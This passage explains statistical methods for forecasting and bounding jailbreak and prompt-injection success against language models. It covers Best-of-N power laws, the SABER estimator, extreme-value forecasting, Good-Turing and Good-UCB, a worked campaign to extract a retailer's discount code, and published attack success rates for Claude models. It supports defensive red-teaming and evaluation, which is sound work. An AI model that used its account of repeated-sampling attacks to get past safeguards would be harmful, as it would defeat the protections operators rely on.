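The first widely used forecast was an empirical pattern. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried 159 harmful requests on the leading models of the time, with small random changes to the request on each attempt. They stopped work on a request at the first success or after 10,000 attempts. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet they met 41% of the goals within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. For most models, the results roughly followed a power law:

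$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N)\approx aN^{-b}$$

This is a straight line on log-log axes. The two Claude figures imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(ASR) by about 1.9. The same line gives an ASR of 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and extended it to 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts were wrong by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be weakest.

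On some models the curve levelled off at high N because of grader errors, although this looked like a limit on what the attack could achieve. When the grader flagged a harmless response, sampling stopped. If a human reviewer later rejected the flag, the goal was recorded as unmet even though most of its budget was unspent. False flags that nobody reviews push the curve up instead. Nguyen and colleagues repeated unchanged requests 100 times, but they leave open how many of the extra successes were real and how many were incoherent answers that got past the grader.

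The average over goals follows a power law, even though the chance of failing on any single goal falls exponentially, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked that the exponential fall holds goal by goal and then explained the average. The easier goals are met first, so harder ones make up more of what is left and progress slows. The average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and under mild conditions the converse is also true. Very hard goals therefore determine the shape of the curve at large N, even though they contribute almost nothing to the average success rate.

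Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports this account. The attack met every goal on that model within the budget, so there was no tail of very hard goals, and ASR@N rose faster than any power law.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the pattern is a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that it gives way to faster, exponential growth at large N, which the paper attributes to the limited number of goals in the datasets. The four-group example behaves the same way. The share of unmet goals falls from 9% at 10,000 attempts to about 0.001% at 100,000, because no goal on the list has a success rate below 0.01% per attempt. The curve therefore depends on the list of goals, and adding a few harder ones would change it.

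### SABER

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built a forecasting method, SABER, on the same idea. They assume that the success rates θ of the different goals follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$$

When α is below 1, the density is very high near zero, which means many hard goals. The method has three steps:

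1. Make n attempts at each goal and count the successes.
2. Find the values of α and β that make those counts most likely.
3. Use them to extend the curve to a larger N.

For large N, the Beta assumption leads to

$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The fraction doesn't depend on N, so it cancels when one compares the unmet share at N attempts with the share already measured at n. This gives the "anchored" formula, which usually worked best:

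$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose an attack meets 40% of the goals within 100 attempts, and the fitted α is 0.3. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or about 70%. If every goal were equally hard, the share of goals left unmet would be 0.6^10, and the forecast would be about 99%.

With α = 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the unmet share, so the forecast for 10,000 attempts is 85%. Error in α makes the forecast uncertain. If the standard error of α is 0.05, the 95% interval at 1,000 attempts runs from 62% to 76%, without accounting for error in the 40% or in the Beta assumption.

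The formula can also be used to estimate how many attempts it would take to meet 95% of the goals. In this example, it would take about 400,000. If α were 0.6, it would take about 6,300. Feng and colleagues write that risk grows rapidly with N when α is small, but their formula implies that it grows slowly.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The tests covered 12 combinations of three attacks, two targets (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two graders, using the same kind of 159-request list as Hughes and colleagues. The researchers made 10,000 attempts per goal to establish the true curve, then forecast ASR@1,000 from a random 100 of those attempts.

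The paper's abstract gives the average error as 1.66 percentage points, which matches the average of the 12 individual errors in the results table, but its introduction gives 1.25. The comparison method, which estimates each goal's success rate separately and puts it into the usual formula, was wrong by 12.04 points. It estimates a success rate of zero for any goal with no success in 100 attempts, so it predicts that the goal will never be met.

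The average error of 1.66 points makes the forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they are, because the true ASR@1,000 was above 97% in six of the 12 combinations, which left little room for a forecast to be too low. The average error in the other six was 2.5 points, and the worst forecast was 82.5% when the true value was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which could lead someone relying on them to decide that an unsafe system is safe.

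A more serious limitation is that all the targets were weak. Every attack met at least 72% of the goals within 1,000 attempts. Against a strong target, a tester might see an ASR@100 of 3%, and these results don't show whether the method would work in that case.

Using fewer goals raised the error moderately, from 1.7 points with all 159 goals to 2.9 with 40. For a fixed total number of attempts, having more goals is generally better than making more attempts at each. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of α was most accurate with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals. On the real data the choice made little difference, with an error of 2.15 points for 50 attempts at each of 159 goals and 2.27 for 200 attempts at each of 40 goals.

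The ranking of the attacks also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the graders, an attack that uses a specially trained model did better on the first attempt than random changes to the text. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and by 1,000 they had met 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the attack using the trained model.

| | Trained attack | Random changes |
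|---|---|---|
| Average single-attempt success (from the fit) | 27% | 15% |
| α | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Unmet share left after a tenfold increase in attempts | 69% | 43% |
| Measured ASR@1,000 | 75% | 93% |

The trained attack was very effective on some goals and nearly useless on others. If a tester had compared the two attacks using one attempt per goal, chosen the trained one, and stopped because it had slowed down, they would have missed many failures that the cruder attack finds.

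### Goals that are never met

A Beta distribution assigns zero probability to a success rate of exactly zero. Under SABER's basic assumption, every goal can therefore be met eventually, and ASR@N always approaches 100%. This assumption rules out an exhausted search from the start, so the method can't provide evidence that a search is exhausted.

Feng and colleagues describe, but don't test, an extension in which a share π of the goals is impossible, so the curve levels off at 1 − π. Their checks of the basic version give some reason to use the extension. The Beta distribution fitted acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations, and the other three tended to have more goals with success rates near 0% or 100% than the distribution predicts.

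Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this extension on their own data, fitting a Beta distribution plus a group of impossible goals. Under the defence that makes the model assess requests first, 33 to 85 of the 100 goals were never met in 100 attempts, depending on the target.

| Target | Measured ASR@100 | Fitted ASR@100 | Forecast ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
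| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The fit underestimated the attack's measured result at 100 attempts. On all three targets, even its forecast for 1,000 attempts was below that result. The researchers concluded that a fit which "misses its own anchor" is no use for predicting results at larger budgets, so they did not extrapolate.

They blame the shape of the distribution, since attacks succeeded often on some goals and only rarely on many others. That is plausible, but the test doesn't cleanly refute SABER, because they fitted the distribution by matching averages and variances, whereas Feng and colleagues chose the most likely parameters. The anchored formula would also have matched the measured figure at 100 attempts by construction, although that wouldn't guarantee an accurate forecast for 1,000.

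The measured figures are also unreliable for strong targets. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the Gemma test with a new random seed on different hardware, the success rate per attempt barely changed (0.22% and 0.20%), but the number of goals met fell from 15 to 8. With only about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, the number of goals met depends partly on luck, and so would any forecast anchored to it.

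### Zero and very small rates

A better distribution probably wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because the data don't contain the information it would need. Suppose 60 of 100 goals remain unmet after 100 attempts each. All 60 may be impossible, or each may have a success rate of 0.01% per attempt. In the second case, there is a 55% chance that all 6,000 attempts on those goals would fail, so the two logs would often look identical. Yet after 10,000 attempts per goal, ASR would be 40% in the first case and about 78% in the second.

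Schaeffer and colleagues describe the same limit. With n attempts per goal, a tester can count the goals with success rates between 0 and 1/n but can't measure their individual rates. Their method chooses a distribution that puts the right share of goals in that range, but the distribution's assumed shape, not the data, determines how they are spread within it. The later *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this fitting method can put too much weight on very low rates, and that fitting the exact counts worked better.

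Resampling the log doesn't help either. The *bootstrap*, a common way to calculate error bars, draws new datasets at random from the existing one. It can drop a goal's only success, but it can't add one to a goal that had none. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 goals, each with a 1% success rate and 100 attempts. The true ASR@100 was 63.4%, but the bootstrap's 95% interval contained it in only 4% of the simulated datasets. When no goal is met, the bootstrap interval is 0% to 0%, whereas an exact calculation for 0 of 100 goals gives an upper limit of 3.6%.

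Pooling the unmet goals and applying the rule of three to them can give an upper bound far below their true success rate, because the goals were selected for having no successes. If 100 goals each have a success rate of 1%, about 37 will still be unmet after 100 attempts each. Those 37 goals have 3,700 unsuccessful attempts between them, so the rule of three would put their success rate below about 0.08%, less than a tenth of the true figure.

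A valid upper limit on the success rate has to allow for the chance that any of the 100 goals went unmet by luck. With 100 attempts per goal, a tester can be 95% confident that every unmet goal has a success rate below about 7%. With 10,000 attempts, the limit is about 0.08%.

Repeated sampling can therefore show only that each unmet goal's success rate is below some bound. For example, 10,000 attempts per goal can support the claim that no unmet goal succeeds more often than once in 1,300 attempts. Showing that the remaining goals are impossible requires other evidence, such as knowing that the retailer's model never receives the discount code.

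### Forecasting rare behaviour in use

A developer may care more about what will happen across millions of ordinary requests than about a list of goals. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures at that scale from a small sample of requests, most or all of which produced no failure.

They start from a request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The retailer could take 1,000 customer messages and, for each, calculate the probability that the model replies with a particular sentence containing the discount code. The calculation uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word, so a developer can measure even a one-in-a-million chance without ever seeing the code leak. This avoids having to tell zero from a very small rate, but it measures only one exact sentence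 when many others would also give the code away.

The researchers then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the size of the sample. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores will often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, then for high scores

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

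They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose that the top 1% of the retailer's messages have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has then shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, as the group became ten times rarer. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold step, the worst of 10,000 messages will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, or one success in 60 tries.

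The method can forecast three quantities:

- the elicitation probability of the worst request;
- the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold;
- the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour when the model answers every request once.

The chance of at least one failure across many requests can be high even when every request looks safe. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of failure, that chance is 63%.

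For the main tests, a language model wrote up to 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results from much larger sets. As a baseline, they used a log-normal distribution fitted to the whole sample. The table gives the typical error as a factor, converted from the average error on a log scale.

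| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 | 50 | 250 |
| Share of requests above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 20 | 330 |

These are large errors in absolute terms. The worst-request forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the average includes some very bad misses. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, so it is the safer of the two. The baseline does badly because it fits the bulk of the requests, which are a poor guide to the few that matter.

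In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. They considered only cases in which none of the 100 sampled requests worked more than half the time. In 75% of these cases, they correctly forecast whether any request in the larger set would work more than half the time. This version doesn't need access to the model's word probabilities, but it takes far more computation and again can't distinguish between requests with no successes. To save effort, the researchers suggest dropping requests that are clearly not among the most dangerous, since only the top ten affect the forecast.

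They also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a red-teaming budget on many requests from a cheap generator or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

All of this assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues varied the number of requests by up to three orders of magnitude, but they did not test different kinds of requests. They point out that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. The retailer's sample of 1,000 messages from last month's customers may be a fair guide to next month's customers but not to someone trying to extract the code. The forecast also uses only ten data points, so another sample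 of the same size could give a noticeably different answer.

### The bias from stopping at the first success

Testers usually stop work on a goal once they have met it, which saves money but makes the log easy to misread. Suppose the first success comes on attempt T. The obvious estimate of the success rate is 1/T, but on average it is much too high:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\right]=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,p(1-p)^{k-1}=\frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}$$

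| True success rate | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.69% |

Early successes cause the error. At a true rate of 1%, one goal in a hundred succeeds on the first attempt and gets an estimate of 100%. Those goals alone add one percentage point to the average estimate. The error is proportionally larger for rarer failures.

This may have affected the early power-law forecasts. Hughes and colleagues estimated their curves by shuffling the recorded attempts for each goal. If a record of T attempts ends at its first success, shuffling puts that success on the first attempt with probability 1/T. That raises the beginning of the curve and makes it look flatter than it is, which could be one reason some forecasts were too low. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by making all 10,000 attempts at every goal, even after a success.

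A budget limit adds a second complication, because some goals never succeed. Suppose 100 goals all have a true rate of 1%, and the tester makes at most 100 attempts at each. About 63 goals succeed, and the tester makes about 6,340 attempts in total. There are three ways to summarise the log:

- Averaging 1/T over the goals that succeeded gives 7.0%.
- Averaging over all goals, with zero for the unmet ones, gives 4.4%.
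- Dividing total successes by total attempts gives 1.0%, which is correct.

The third method works only if all goals are equally hard. If one goal has a 50% success rate and another has 0.1%, sampling usually stops after a couple of attempts on the first but uses nearly the whole budget on the second, so the hard goal accounts for most of the attempts. Dividing total successes by total attempts then gives roughly 1%, although the average of the two rates is 25%.

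When goals differ, the tester should keep two numbers for each goal, its attempts and its successes, and fit the distribution of success rates to all of them together. Under a Beta distribution, the probability of the record for a goal that succeeded on attempt T is

$$\frac{B(\alpha+1,\;\beta+T-1)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

and for a goal that ran out of budget after n attempts it is

$$\frac{B(\alpha,\;\beta+n)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

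where B is the beta function. The tester multiplies these together and finds the α and β that make the product largest. Stopping at the first success does no harm here, because T − 1 failures followed by a success have the same probability whether or not the tester planned to stop there. An unmet goal counts as n failures, which is all that the tester knows about it, and not as a success rate of zero.

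*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* gives a version of this calculation that allows a different number of attempts for each goal, as do Feng and colleagues. When Feng and colleagues tested theirs, errors were somewhat higher than with equal budgets. But they assigned the budgets at random, so they didn't test forecasts from logs that end at the first success. Such logs contain less information, since a goal that would have succeeded 30 times in 100 attempts contributes only one success.

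A tester who only wants the curve up to the budget needs no distribution at all. If every goal had the same limit, ASR@N is simply the share of goals whose first success came by attempt N. If the limits differed, the tester can borrow the method that medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial early. Suppose 40 of 100 goals succeed within 100 attempts. The tester can afford to continue with only 30 of the other 60, and ten of those succeed by attempt 1,000. Counting 50 successes out of 100 gives an ASR@1,000 of 50%, which wrongly treats the 30 abandoned goals as if they had failed 1,000 times. The better estimate multiplies the share unmet at each stage:

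$$1-\frac{60}{100}\times\frac{20}{30}=60\%$$

This works only if the tester chose which goals to continue without regard to how hard they looked. If the tester dropped the 30 that seemed hopeless, the remaining goals were easier than average, and 60% is too high.

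## Setting, applying and reporting a stopping rule

Estimates of what a search has missed go wrong when the search adapts, when the tester checks too often, or when the tester drops goals that look hopeless. A tester can avoid most of these errors by working in a fixed order:

1. Define the failure types, and write down when two failures count as the same one.
2. Fix the budget, the threshold and the grader.
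3. Search with feedback to discover failures, and repair them.
4. Measure the repaired target with fresh, independent draws from a stated distribution that the search did not shape.

The first two steps have to come before any attempts because each choice can change the verdict. Otherwise, a tester under pressure to finish could merge a few failure types, raise the grader's threshold or relax the target, and each change would look reasonable at the time.

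### Why discovery and measurement need separate data

A feedback search concentrates on inputs that are likely to make the model fail. If 400 of its 20,000 attempts make the model reveal the discount code, the 2% failure rate applies to the search, not to the retailer's customers, who mostly ask about deliveries. Adaptive bias can also cause the log to understate the failure rate.

A measurement sample supports a proper bound only for the distribution it came from. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test how well an automatic safety check resisted prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly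 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

The two results are compatible. By the rule of three, 720 clean runs put the failure rate on those scenarios below about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario tend to agree, the evidence is closer to that from 72 independent runs, and the bound is about 4%. Neither bound covers attacks outside those scenarios. A campaign therefore needs discovery to find what a determined person can do, as well as measurement to estimate how often failures occur under stated conditions.

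Once the developer has repaired the failures that the search found, those inputs will probably pass, but that is little evidence that other inputs will. Machine-learning researchers keep training and test data apart for the same reason. If the tester finds a failure in the measurement sample and the developer repairs it, that sample has become discovery data and the tester has to draw a new one.

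The stated distribution can represent attacks instead of ordinary use. The tester could write instructions for an attack generator before the search starts and leave them unchanged. The bound would then cover attackers who behave like that generator, but not attackers who adapt.

### Failure types as species

If the tester counts only failure types, the Good-Turing estimator estimates the chance that the next draw shows a new type of failure. In ordinary software, the same input usually gives the same result, and a crash happens at a particular place in the code. Neither is true of a language model, and the grader also makes errors.

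Someone has to decide which failures belong together, and the estimate depends heavily on that decision. Suppose 2,000 independent draws from a hostile generator produce 60 failures. The table groups the same 60 failures in four ways.

| Failures are one type if they share | Types | Singletons | Good-Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact wording of the answer | 56 | 52 | 2.6% |
| The topic and the form of the leak | 21 | 9 | 0.45% |
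| The form of the leak | 8 | 2 | 0.1% |
| The goal | 3 | 0 | 0% |

Each estimate measures something different. The next draw may well contain a leak in new words, but it is unlikely to contain one in a new form. Merging types never raises the estimate, because a merged type has appeared at least twice. A tester who chooses the grouping afterwards can therefore meet almost any threshold. The last two estimates are also too low to claim, because they are below 3/n, which is 0.15% here.

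A sensible rule is to count two failures as one type if a single repair would stop both. This rule is harder to apply to a language model than to a program, since one round of training may remove many failures or none. Two people can test the rule by separately sorting the same 50 failures. If they often disagree, the threshold means little, and the tester should report the estimate at two levels of grouping.

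Random answers cause a different problem. If each draw is a new input with one response, the estimator applies as before, but many testers send a short list of inputs several times each. Suppose the retailer sends 200 messages ten times each, and 12 of them each produce a failure type that no other message does. Three of those types appear once, and nine appear three times, always in answers to the same message. Counting by response gives three singletons in 2,000, or 0.15%. But the estimator's logic requires setting aside each message together with all its answers, and all 12 types then count as new. They account for 30 responses, so the chance that one answer to a new message shows a new type is about 1.5%, ten times the first estimate.

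Grader errors create *false singletons*. Suppose a target has five real singletons in 10,000 draws, and the grader wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless answers. That adds about 20 false flags. If each looks different, the tester counts 25 singletons and estimates 0.25% instead of 0.05%. More testing doesn't help, because 100,000 draws would produce about 200 false flags. The estimate would stay near 0.2%, so a tester with a threshold of 0.1% would never stop.

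This is easy to fix, because a person can read every apparent singleton. Missed failures distort the count less. If the grader misses a fifth of failures at random, ten singletons and five types seen twice become about 9.6 singletons on average, because types seen twice that lose one of their two failures replace most of the singletons that were missed. But a type that the grader always misses is never counted.

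### Dividing attempts between generators

A tester with several generators has to decide which one makes the next attempt. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2018) studied this problem for electricity grids in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*. Operators may have only minutes to find which of more than 100,000 possible faults could bring down the system, too little time to simulate them all. They can draw likely candidates from several distributions, but they gain nothing from finding the same dangerous fault twice.

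Their method, Good-UCB, combines the Good-Turing estimator with an upper confidence bound. It gives the next attempt to the generator with the largest index:

$$\text{index}_i=\frac{U_i}{n_i}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(4t)}{n_i}}$$

Here n_i is the number of attempts that generator i has made, and t is the number of the next attempt in the whole campaign. U_i is the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once in the campaign and were produced by generator i. The first term estimates the share of the generator's output that would show an unseen type of failure. The second term, weighted by the constant C, allows for uncertainty and is large for generators that have made few attempts.

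The table shows three generators after 1,000 attempts, with C = 0.1.

| Generator | Attempts | Failures | Singletons | Estimate | Allowance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about offers | 600 | 90 | 6 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Messages in Polish | 300 | 24 | 9 | 3.0% | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| Complaints about orders | 100 | 5 | 2 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.9% |

Questions about offers fail most often, at 15%, so a method that follows the failure rate, such as CART's, would favour them. Good-UCB ranks them last because nearly all their failures are repeats. It picks complaints to test next, even though Polish messages have a higher estimated unseen share, because 100 attempts on complaints are too few to rule out a large unseen share there.

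The method assumes that each generator draws independently from a distribution that never changes, so a rewriting loop such as PAIR can't serve as one of the generators. The search does use feedback, but the grades affect only which generator runs next, so the estimate for each generator remains usable.

The proofs also assume that no failure type can come from two generators. When generators overlap, the greedy rule of always choosing the one most likely to produce a new failure type may not be best, even if the tester knows every probability. Bubeck and colleagues give an example with three generators and two attempts, where the greedy rule averages 1.40 failures and a different choice averages 1.44.

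Under these assumptions, they compare Good-UCB with an oracle that always knows which generator has the largest unseen share. On average, Good-UCB's shortfall in discoveries after t attempts with K generators is at most

$$17\sqrt{Kt\log t}+20\sqrt{Kt}+K+K\log(t/K)$$

This is of little use for a campaign of ordinary size. With three generators and 10,000 attempts, the limit is about 12,400 discoveries, more than the number of attempts.

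The main theorem is about waiting time instead. With high probability, Good-UCB brings every generator's unseen share below a level λ about as soon as an all-knowing strategy would bring it below a slightly lower level, plus an extra term for the cost of learning. A simplified case shows the benefit. Suppose each generator chooses evenly among N inputs of its own, and a share q_i of generator i's inputs are failures. For large N, the number of attempts needed is about

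$$N\sum_{q_i>\lambda}\ln\frac{q_i}{\lambda}\quad\text{for Good-UCB},\qquad NK\ln\frac{q_{\max}}{\lambda}\quad\text{for taking turns}$$

In one simulation, the failure shares of seven generators halved from each generator to the next, from 51.2% down to 0.8%. With 10,000 inputs per generator and λ = 0.8%, the formulas give about 146,000 attempts for Good-UCB and 291,000 for taking turns. If all the generators were equally good, both methods would need the same number of attempts.

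In the simulations, Good-UCB did better than taking turns even with only 128 inputs per generator, although it was clearly behind the oracle. It also did better than taking turns in a test that broke the simplified case's assumptions. In that test, five overlapping generators drew whole numbers, and prime numbers counted as failures. The test used C = 0.1 and C = 0.02, and the smaller value seemed preferable because discoveries were rare.

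The index can also show when every generator has little left to find. If all the indices are below 1%, each generator's unseen share is probably below 1% too. But the proof of this requires a C of about 4, and at that value the allowance alone keeps the index above 1% until each of three generators has made about three million attempts. With C = 0.1, about 930 attempts each would be enough if no singletons were left, but no theorem covers that choice. It is therefore reasonable to end discovery when the indices are low, but low indices are weak evidence of safety. The index also covers only the generators in use, so it can't reveal a failure that none of them would produce.

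### A campaign from start to finish

Suppose the retailer now plans a full campaign.

The retailer plans to keep its original three goals. Two failures are the same type if they meet the same goal and one repair would stop both. The tester may use up to 12,000 attempts for discovery, and will stop the broad search once every Good-UCB index is below 1%, with C = 0.1. One grader guides the search. A second grader, which is not used in the search, will grade the measurement phase. In a pilot, this second grader caught 40 of 50 failures that people had found by reading, so its sensitivity is about 80%. The retailer will release the model if the upper bound on the failure rate, corrected for missed failures, is at most 0.15%.

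**Broad search.** The three generators run under Good-UCB until the indices fall below the threshold, after 7,600 attempts.

| Generator | Attempts | Singletons | Estimate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about offers | 1,600 | 3 | 0.19% | 0.99% |
| Messages in Polish | 3,600 | 16 | 0.44% | 0.98% |
| Complaints about orders | 2,400 | 8 | 0.33% | 0.99% |

The grader's flags included 41 apparent singletons. A person read each one as it came in and rejected 14 as false positives, which would otherwise have kept the search going. The confirmed failures fall into 58 types, with at least one type for each of the three goals.

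**Repair and replay.** The developer repairs the causes, and the tester sends one input from each type 20 more times. None of these 1,160 attempts fails. This is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software, because an input that still fails 14% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 20 times in a row. The tester also sends 240 new messages from the three generators to check whether the repairs have caused obvious new problems.

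**Targeted search.** The tester uses the remaining 3,000 attempts on the most serious goal, getting the model to state the code. They run a rewriting loop 30 times, with up to 100 messages per run and nothing carried over between runs. No run succeeds. Each run counts as one trial, so the 95% upper bound on the chance that a single run succeeds is about 10%. This bound is loose for 3,000 attempts, but it is the only figure in the campaign that applies to an attacker who adapts.

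**Measurement.** The tester draws 3,000 messages at random from the previous month's customer messages and collects one answer to each. The second grader flags five answers, and a person finds all five harmless. Zero failures in 3,000 draws gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1% per draw. The grader catches only 80% of failures, so the bound on the true rate is

$$\frac{0.1\%}{0.8}=0.125\%$$

This barely meets the plan's condition. The sensitivity estimate comes from 50 cases and has a 95% interval of 67% to 89%. At 67% sensitivity, the bound would be almost exactly 0.15%.

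At 10,000 messages a day, the retailer could still have about 12 leaks a day. A service with a million uses a day could have about 1,000 failures a day at the 0.1% bound, or 1,250 after the correction. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 draws are too few to show that. Supporting a claim of at most one failure a day at that scale would take about three million clean draws, even with a perfect grader.

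The plan would also fail many good systems. A target with a true failure rate of 0.05%, a third of what the retailer permits, would complete the measurement phase with no detected failures only 30% of the time. For a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate of about one in 23,000. A retailer that finds this too strict should plan a larger sample and allow a few failures.

If the sample had contained one confirmed failure, the corrected bound would have been about 0.2%, and the model would not have passed. Making another 3,000 draws and testing again would bring back the problem of checking the results too often, so a plan that allows for more draws should use a confidence sequence from the start.

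### When each stopping rule is defensible

*Stopping at a fixed budget* is the easiest rule to follow and to check. It is a good choice for comparing two models or two versions of a safeguard, because both get the same effort. It is also reasonable when an outside deadline determines when the search ends. The report should only describe what was done and found, as in "we made 12,000 attempts and found 58 types", because reaching the budget is no reason to believe that few types remain to be found.

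*Stopping after a quiet period* works better as a rule for changing methods than for ending a campaign. At the end of the retailer's broad search, 27 singletons in 7,600 attempts imply a new failure type about every 280 attempts. At that rate, any given stretch of 500 attempts has about a 17% chance of producing nothing new, so someone watching for such a stretch would probably see one early. The rule is defensible for a company that tests hundreds of programs and loses little by leaving one too soon.

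Of these rules, only *stopping at an estimated risk* leads directly to a claim about the target. It needs independent draws, a stated distribution and a grader with known error rates, so it belongs in the measurement phase. It suits accidental failures in ordinary use better than deliberate attacks.

*Weighing cost against harm* means checking whether further testing is worth its cost. Suppose another 1,000 random customer messages would cost $200 to send and grade, each leak costs the retailer $50, and an undiscovered failure would persist for 180 days. The table shows the value of those 1,000 tests if one failure of the given frequency exists.

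| Frequency of the failure | Loss if it stays | Chance of finding it | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 messages | $9,000 | 9.5% | about $860 |
| 1 in 100,000 messages | $900 | 1.0% | about $9 |

Looking for a failure that is ten times rarer is worth about a hundredth as much, because the failure does a tenth of the harm and is a tenth as likely to turn up. An ordinary business therefore has a good argument for stopping once the common failures are gone. If each leak costs $5,000, however, even the rarer failure would justify spending the $200.

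The calculation requires a guess about failures nobody has seen, and it stops being useful when one failure could be catastrophic. If the potential loss is large enough, almost any further test appears worthwhile, so testers following the rule would never stop. When the failure would be a model helping with biological weapons, for example, it makes more sense to base the testing budget on what a capable attacker could spend and to use the strongest search available.

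Combining criteria is usually best. The retailer's plan uses estimated novelty to decide when to end the broad search, a budget as a backstop, and estimated risk to decide whether to release.

### What a report should contain

For the retailer's campaign, the report might contain these entries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goals | State the code, confirm a guess, apply the discount wrongly; one failure type per goal and repair |
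| Attempts per goal | 7,600 across all three goals; 3,000 more on stating the code, in 30 separate runs |
| Access | Messages and answers only, as for a customer; no limit on accounts |
| Methods | Three fixed generators under Good-UCB, then a rewriting loop, with the generator model named |
| Grader errors | Second grader catches 80% of failures (67% to 89%); a person read every flag in the measurement phase |
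| Stopping rule | All indices below 1% or 12,000 attempts; then 3,000 draws, with a corrected bound of at most 0.15% |
| Result | 58 types found and repaired; then no successes in 30 runs and no failures in 3,000 draws |
| Events that reopen testing | A new model, instructions or tools; a change in who uses the system; a leak in use; a new attack method or a much stronger generator; a fault in the grader |

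The last row matters because a better model for writing attacks can make an old result out of date, even if the target hasn't changed.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its models, now contain much of this. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Publishing all three rates is much more informative than publishing one because together they show that some attack scenarios were far harder than others. If every scenario had been equally hard, the success rate would have risen from 4.7% to over 99% by 100 attempts.

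Reports have to give the test conditions along with the success rates. The Decoder describes those three figures as results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, while VentureBeat attributes them to coding environments. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards on. The reported rate for this model therefore ranges from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards. The card for Opus 4.8 also separates results by setting. VentureBeat gives the success rate for single attempts at coding as 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards.

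The number of attempts varies between results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives attack success rates after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, with 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A reader can compare these two rates with each other but not with the 63% for Opus 4.5, which was measured after 100 attempts.

Current reporting is weakest when no attack succeeds. The Decoder also reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 2.3% for similar scenarios and attackers of similar skill. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives a margin of error for most rates, but not for rates of 0% or 100%. This may be because the usual formula gives a margin of zero at those rates, even though the true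 rates are still uncertain.

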